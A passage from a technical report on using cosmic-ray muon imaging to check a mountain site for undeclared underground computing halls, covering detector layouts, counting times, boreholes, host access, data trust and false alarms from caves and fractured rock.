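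A real site would rarely have a room at every point of the honeycomb. If the declared rooms occupied only the central 200 by 200 m, detectors inside them would cover about 35% of the required area at a height of 50 m. The rest would be off to the side, and far fewer muons arrive from that direction.

### Halls beside the declared level

The next table shows the same hall at different horizontal positions, with its floor still 50 m above the detector. The inspectors tilt a one-square-metre detector to face the hall. The times apply if the inspectors know the expected count exactly.

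| Angle from the vertical | Horizontal distance to the hall | Rock along the path | Flux (per cm² sr day) | Time to five sigma |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0° | 0 m | 150 m | 1.5 | 1.7 days |
| 45° | 50 m | 212 m | 0.8 | 1 week |
| 60° | 90 m | 300 m | 0.4 | 5 weeks |
| 70° | 145 m | 440 m | 0.2 | 6 to 7 months |

The flux at large angles is uncertain. *The muon intensity in the Felsenkeller shallow underground laboratory* (2019) reports that, in a laboratory in Dresden, the flux under flat ground fell with angle as the cosine to the power 1.84, slightly more slowly than the usual cos² rule. Gadey and colleagues simulated a steeper fall. Under about 100 m of standard rock, the ratio of the flux at 40 degrees to the overhead flux was some 30% lower than at the surface. If they are right, the counts at 45 degrees would take perhaps 40% longer than in the table. The Dresden result was measured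 rather than simulated, but under thinner rock than in this example, so the inspectors should measure the angular distribution at the site.

A hall on the same level as the detector is practically invisible. From 50 m away, a hall 5 m high fills only the lowest 6 degrees above the horizon, and muons arriving at 6 degrees have crossed more than 1.4 km of rock. A five-sigma excess requires thousands of muons, but at most about one a day would reach the detector from the direction of the hall. A muon beam between two tunnels would not help yet, because the laser-driven sources built so far are too weak to cross 50 m of rock, and conventional accelerators that could do it are too large to bring to the site.

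A telescope on the mountainside helps only if it is lower than the hall and the hall is close to the slope. Suppose one side of the mountain falls away at 45 degrees to a valley 100 m below the declared level, and an undeclared hall on that level is 50 m in from the slope. From a telescope at the foot of the slope, the hall is about 34 degrees above the horizon. Muons from that direction cross about 450 m of mountain, and the hall raises the count by a little under 5%.

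One square metre of detector would record about 13 muons a day from the direction of the hall, so ten such telescopes would need about 12 weeks to reach five sigma. With an uncertainty of 0.5% in the expected count, they would need 17 weeks, and with 1% they would never reach five sigma. The two trackers at Vesuvius differed by up to 30%, which suggests how difficult it would be to keep the uncertainty that low. If the inspectors suspected one spot only 50 m behind the face, drilling would be quicker.

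A mountainside telescope is more useful for checking an anomaly that detectors inside the mountain have already found. Its lines of sight cross theirs at a large angle, which helps establish how high up the anomaly is. The inspectors would also know which part of the image to examine. For a full search beside the declared rooms, they would need detectors below the level of those rooms.

### Halls below the declared level

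Detectors in the declared rooms provide no information about the rock under the floor. Suppose the inspectors want to find halls with floors up to 30 m below the declared level, and place detectors 50 m below the deepest of those floors, or 80 m below the declared level. The detectors then have about 230 m of rock above them, and the overhead flux is 0.5 muons per cm² sr day, about a third of the flux in the declared rooms.

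A gallery at that depth would have space for one-square-metre detectors. A detector directly under the hall would need about nine days to reach five sigma. Where three views meet, at 45 degrees, the detectors would need about five weeks. But a single gallery with a detector position every 50 m clears a strip only 87 m wide. Covering the whole area would take six parallel galleries, or 3 km of tunnel. Unless the host already had galleries there, digging them would be out of proportion to the inspection.

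If there is a deep valley next to the site, drillers or miners could also start on its flank and work horizontally under the declared halls without disturbing them. Telescopes left on the flank itself would have the same trouble as in the previous example, but worse, because a deeper hall is closer to their horizon.

Boreholes from the floor of the declared rooms are more practical. The narrow detector that Arratia and colleagues designed would fit, but a single unit would record only about five muons a day from a hall at 45 degrees from the vertical, so the inspectors would have to stack several units in every hole. The table compares two layouts and gives times for a hall at the point where three views meet.

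| Useful view from the vertical | Distance between holes | Holes | Units in each hole | Total drilling | Time to five sigma |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 45° | 87 m | 39 | 5 | 3.1 km | 12 weeks |
| Up to 60° | 150 m | 13 | 10 | 1 km | 6 months |

These times are minimums because they assume perfect detectors and an exactly known expected count. For a 95% chance of reaching five sigma, the detectors would have to count for nearly twice as long. The hall raises the count by only 6 or 7%, so the uncertainty in the expected count would have to be well below 1%. Nobody has yet used a complete detector of this design in a borehole, and this inspection would need 195 of them.

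The alternative is to drill until a hole breaks into a hall. To be sure of hitting a hall 20 m wide, the inspectors would need a hole roughly every 17 m. That is about 1,000 holes, each at least 30 m deep, or around 30 km of drilling in total. Muon imaging would need only 39 holes with detectors, although that would still be a large engineering project inside a working computing centre.

If the host accepts boreholes, the inspectors could use them to image the rock below the declared rooms and most of the rock to the side that the detectors in those rooms miss. A hall on the declared level is about 80 m above the bottom of the holes, so muons that pass through it reach detectors there from well above the horizon. The declared halls would appear in the same images, so the inspectors would have to subtract them accurately before they could see anything else.

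The rock below the deepest detector would still be unexamined, however deep that detector is. Placing detectors deeper means fewer muons, longer counts and stricter limits on error. The agreement would have to specify a depth, and the inspectors' report should say that they cleared the rock only down to that depth.

### What the host must grant

In a report on muon imaging, the International Atomic Energy Agency considers the method suitable where days or more of exposure are available. Inspecting this site would take months and require information that only the host has.

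| The host grants | Why the inspectors need it |
|---|---|
| Terrain data, with the right to repeat the survey | An error of 65 cm in the thickness of the rock changes the count by 1% |
| Rock cores, density measurements and geological maps | A density error of about 0.01 g/cm³ also changes the count by 1% |
| Plans of the declared rooms, with the right to scan them by laser | The rooms affect the counts, especially in boreholes |
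| Floor space and power | Each detector takes up one or two square metres and may need up to 300 W |
| At least four months of undisturbed presence | Moving a detector or interrupting its power spoils the count |
| Control of the detectors and the raw data | The inspectors have to know that the counts are real |
| Permission to drill at an anomaly | A muon image cannot show whether missing mass is a room |

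The terrain data are the easiest of these to check, since an aircraft with a laser scanner can measure a hillside to much better than 65 cm. They are also indispensable, because inspectors with an inaccurate map could mistake a cliff or a gully for a hall. At the Dresden laboratory, physicists found that the muon flux peaked towards a nearby cliff, where there was less rock in the way.

The mountain's average density is harder to establish. The inspectors could hardly determine it to 0.01 g/cm³ from a few cores, so they would rely on comparing neighbouring directions. Another 1.7 m of water overhead would also change the count by 1%, and heavy snow or a rise in groundwater between two rounds of measurement could approach that amount. An extra detector kept in one place throughout would help the inspectors notice such changes, as well as seasonal changes in the muon flux.

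Power would be a minor concern at a site that already supplies thousands of chips. Space might be a bigger problem, since a working data centre has little free floor, and the best detector positions may be in aisles or service tunnels. Ahmadi and colleagues note that space, access and power often limit muon surveys underground. The inspectors would probably have to accept some smaller detectors in awkward places and leave them there longer.

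### Secrecy and trustworthy data

The host would have little reason to worry about its computers, which hardly show up in muon images, but it might want to keep other tunnels overhead secret. Precise terrain and rock data might be sensitive too.

Arms-control inspectors have faced a similar conflict over warheads. *Cosmic Ray Muon Radiography Applications in Safeguards and Arms Control* describes the need to establish unequivocally whether an object is a warhead without revealing how it works. Searching for a hall is a little easier in this respect, because the question concerns only a void's size and location. The inspectors need to know that an unrelated tunnel isn't a computing hall, but not what it is for.

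Inspectors have some experience with confirming that something is absent from a military site. In a March 2023 trial, they tested ways to verify that a Swiss army facility held no nuclear weapons, according to the *Menzingen Verification Experiment Report* (2023) from UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute. *First Steps Towards a Muon Bunker Telescope* (Datz and Kütt, 2023) proposes using muons for the same purpose in weapons bunkers. However, the Swiss inspection lasted one day, and a host that would accept such a short visit might well refuse four months of continuous measurement.

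A computer could protect the host by analysing the counts and reporting only whether it had found a void as large as the suspected hall. The inspectors would have good reason to refuse. Alvarez's team at Khafre's pyramid had to correct its data repeatedly before the false chambers disappeared, and a yes-or-no report would hide such problems. The inspectors could not check whether a correction had also removed a real hall.

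Keeping the raw data at the site seems a better compromise. Both sides could store the data on a computer in a locked room that neither could enter alone. The inspectors would work there with full access to the counts, run blind tests with simulated halls, and take away only a coarse map. Before the survey, the host could deposit a sealed plan of its other tunnels. If an anomaly appeared where the plan showed a tunnel, the host would unseal only that part of the plan. The inspectors would still need to confirm what the tunnel contained, perhaps through a short escorted visit.

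Both sides also have to trust the detectors. If the inspectors bring their own, the host may fear hidden microphones or radio transmitters, but if the host supplies them, the inspectors may doubt the counts. The two sides could build a batch together, let the inspectors pick some at random for use, and let each side take others apart. Each detector could add a digital signature to its data to reveal any later change.

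Inspectors can also make physical checks. The declared halls should appear in the right places in the borehole images. If inspectors turn a detector by 90 degrees without notice, a real void should move in the image along with the rest of the mountain, while a detector fault should stay in the same place. This test takes little effort and would catch both equipment problems and false data.

### Caves, weak rock and other false alarms

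With a five-sigma threshold, chance would almost never produce a false alarm, even with about 500 hall-sized patches in the search area at any one height. False alarms would come instead from errors in the expected count and from real gaps or weak places in the rock.

A survey near Budapest shows what those can look like. Balázs, Nyitrai and colleagues (2023), in *3D Muographic Inversion in the Exploration of Cavities and Low-density Fractured Zones*, searched for caves above the Királylaki tunnel, which lies under 40 to 60 m of rock. They used a 0.16 m² detector at seven positions, for about a month each, and found several large low-density regions. Some came close to the tunnel's roof, so the team drilled three holes into them, between 5.4 and 9.2 m long.

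None of the holes reached a cave. The low-density regions were wide cracks filled with powdered dolomite, which had a density of about 1.8 g/cm³, against 2.6 to 2.7 for the intact rock. The muon map had correctly located the missing mass, placing the edges of the cracks to within 20 cm, but the team had to drill to find out that the cracks were full of powder.

In standard rock, a crack filled with this powder would have to extend about 16 m along the muons' path to look like a 5 m hall. Inspectors could not reliably tell the two apart from the reconstructed density. To get a stable answer, Balázs and colleagues weighted their calculation towards densities close to that of solid rock. In a simulated test, this made an empty cavity look partly filled and spread some of its missing mass along the lines of sight. An empty hall could therefore appear in the map as a larger region of weak rock.

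Natural caves can be as large as the suspected hall. In *The application of muon tomography to monitoring safety and safeguarding*, Thompson, Aymanns and colleagues (2025) added caves 10 to 25 m across to a detailed computer model of Grimsel, an underground research site in Switzerland. A small detector could find them at a depth of 20 m in days to a year, depending on how much material filled them. The inspectors might find many such caves in limestone but would expect fewer in sound granite, where each anomaly would deserve more suspicion.

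Shape helps somewhat to tell them apart. A hall for computers needs a level floor and a regular outline, whereas cracks are often steep and narrow and caves tend to be irregular. To determine the shape, the inspectors would move several detectors to positions around the anomaly and count muons for a few more weeks. This second round would also give them their first good measurement of the anomaly's height, because at 50 m the 39-position layout puts most places in view of only one detector. Positions along a single straight tunnel would work poorly because they all view a given part of the rock in the same plane.

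Gravity readings would add little. The missing rock would weaken gravity by about 18 microgal at a distance of 50 m, which is measurable in good conditions, but a powder-filled crack with the same missing mass could have much the same effect.

Sometimes the host could explain an anomaly without drilling. After the survey of the British railway tunnel, the railway authorities confirmed the unknown void. A host could produce old mining records, or take the inspectors to a tunnel it had left off the plans by mistake. Records alone would be weak evidence, since the host has an interest in the answer, but the inspectors could check them against the anomaly's size and position.

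Otherwise, someone has to drill. A hole aimed at the middle of a hall 20 m wide can be off by nearly 10 m to either side and still enter it, so one or two holes should be enough if the muon survey has determined the height reasonably well. The inspectors would keep the core and, if the drill broke through, lower a camera. They should also record how the drill advances, because a gap in the core could be either a cavity or powder washed away by the drilling water, which is how most of the powder was lost at Budapest.

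Drilling could let water into the declared halls or damage cables, and the host would want to approve each route. The agreement should settle in advance how large an anomaly justifies a hole, how many holes the inspectors may drill and how quickly the host must respond. If the host refuses, the inspectors should record that part of the rock as unresolved. They could not call the site clear, although a muon excess alone would not prove that the host had built a hall there.
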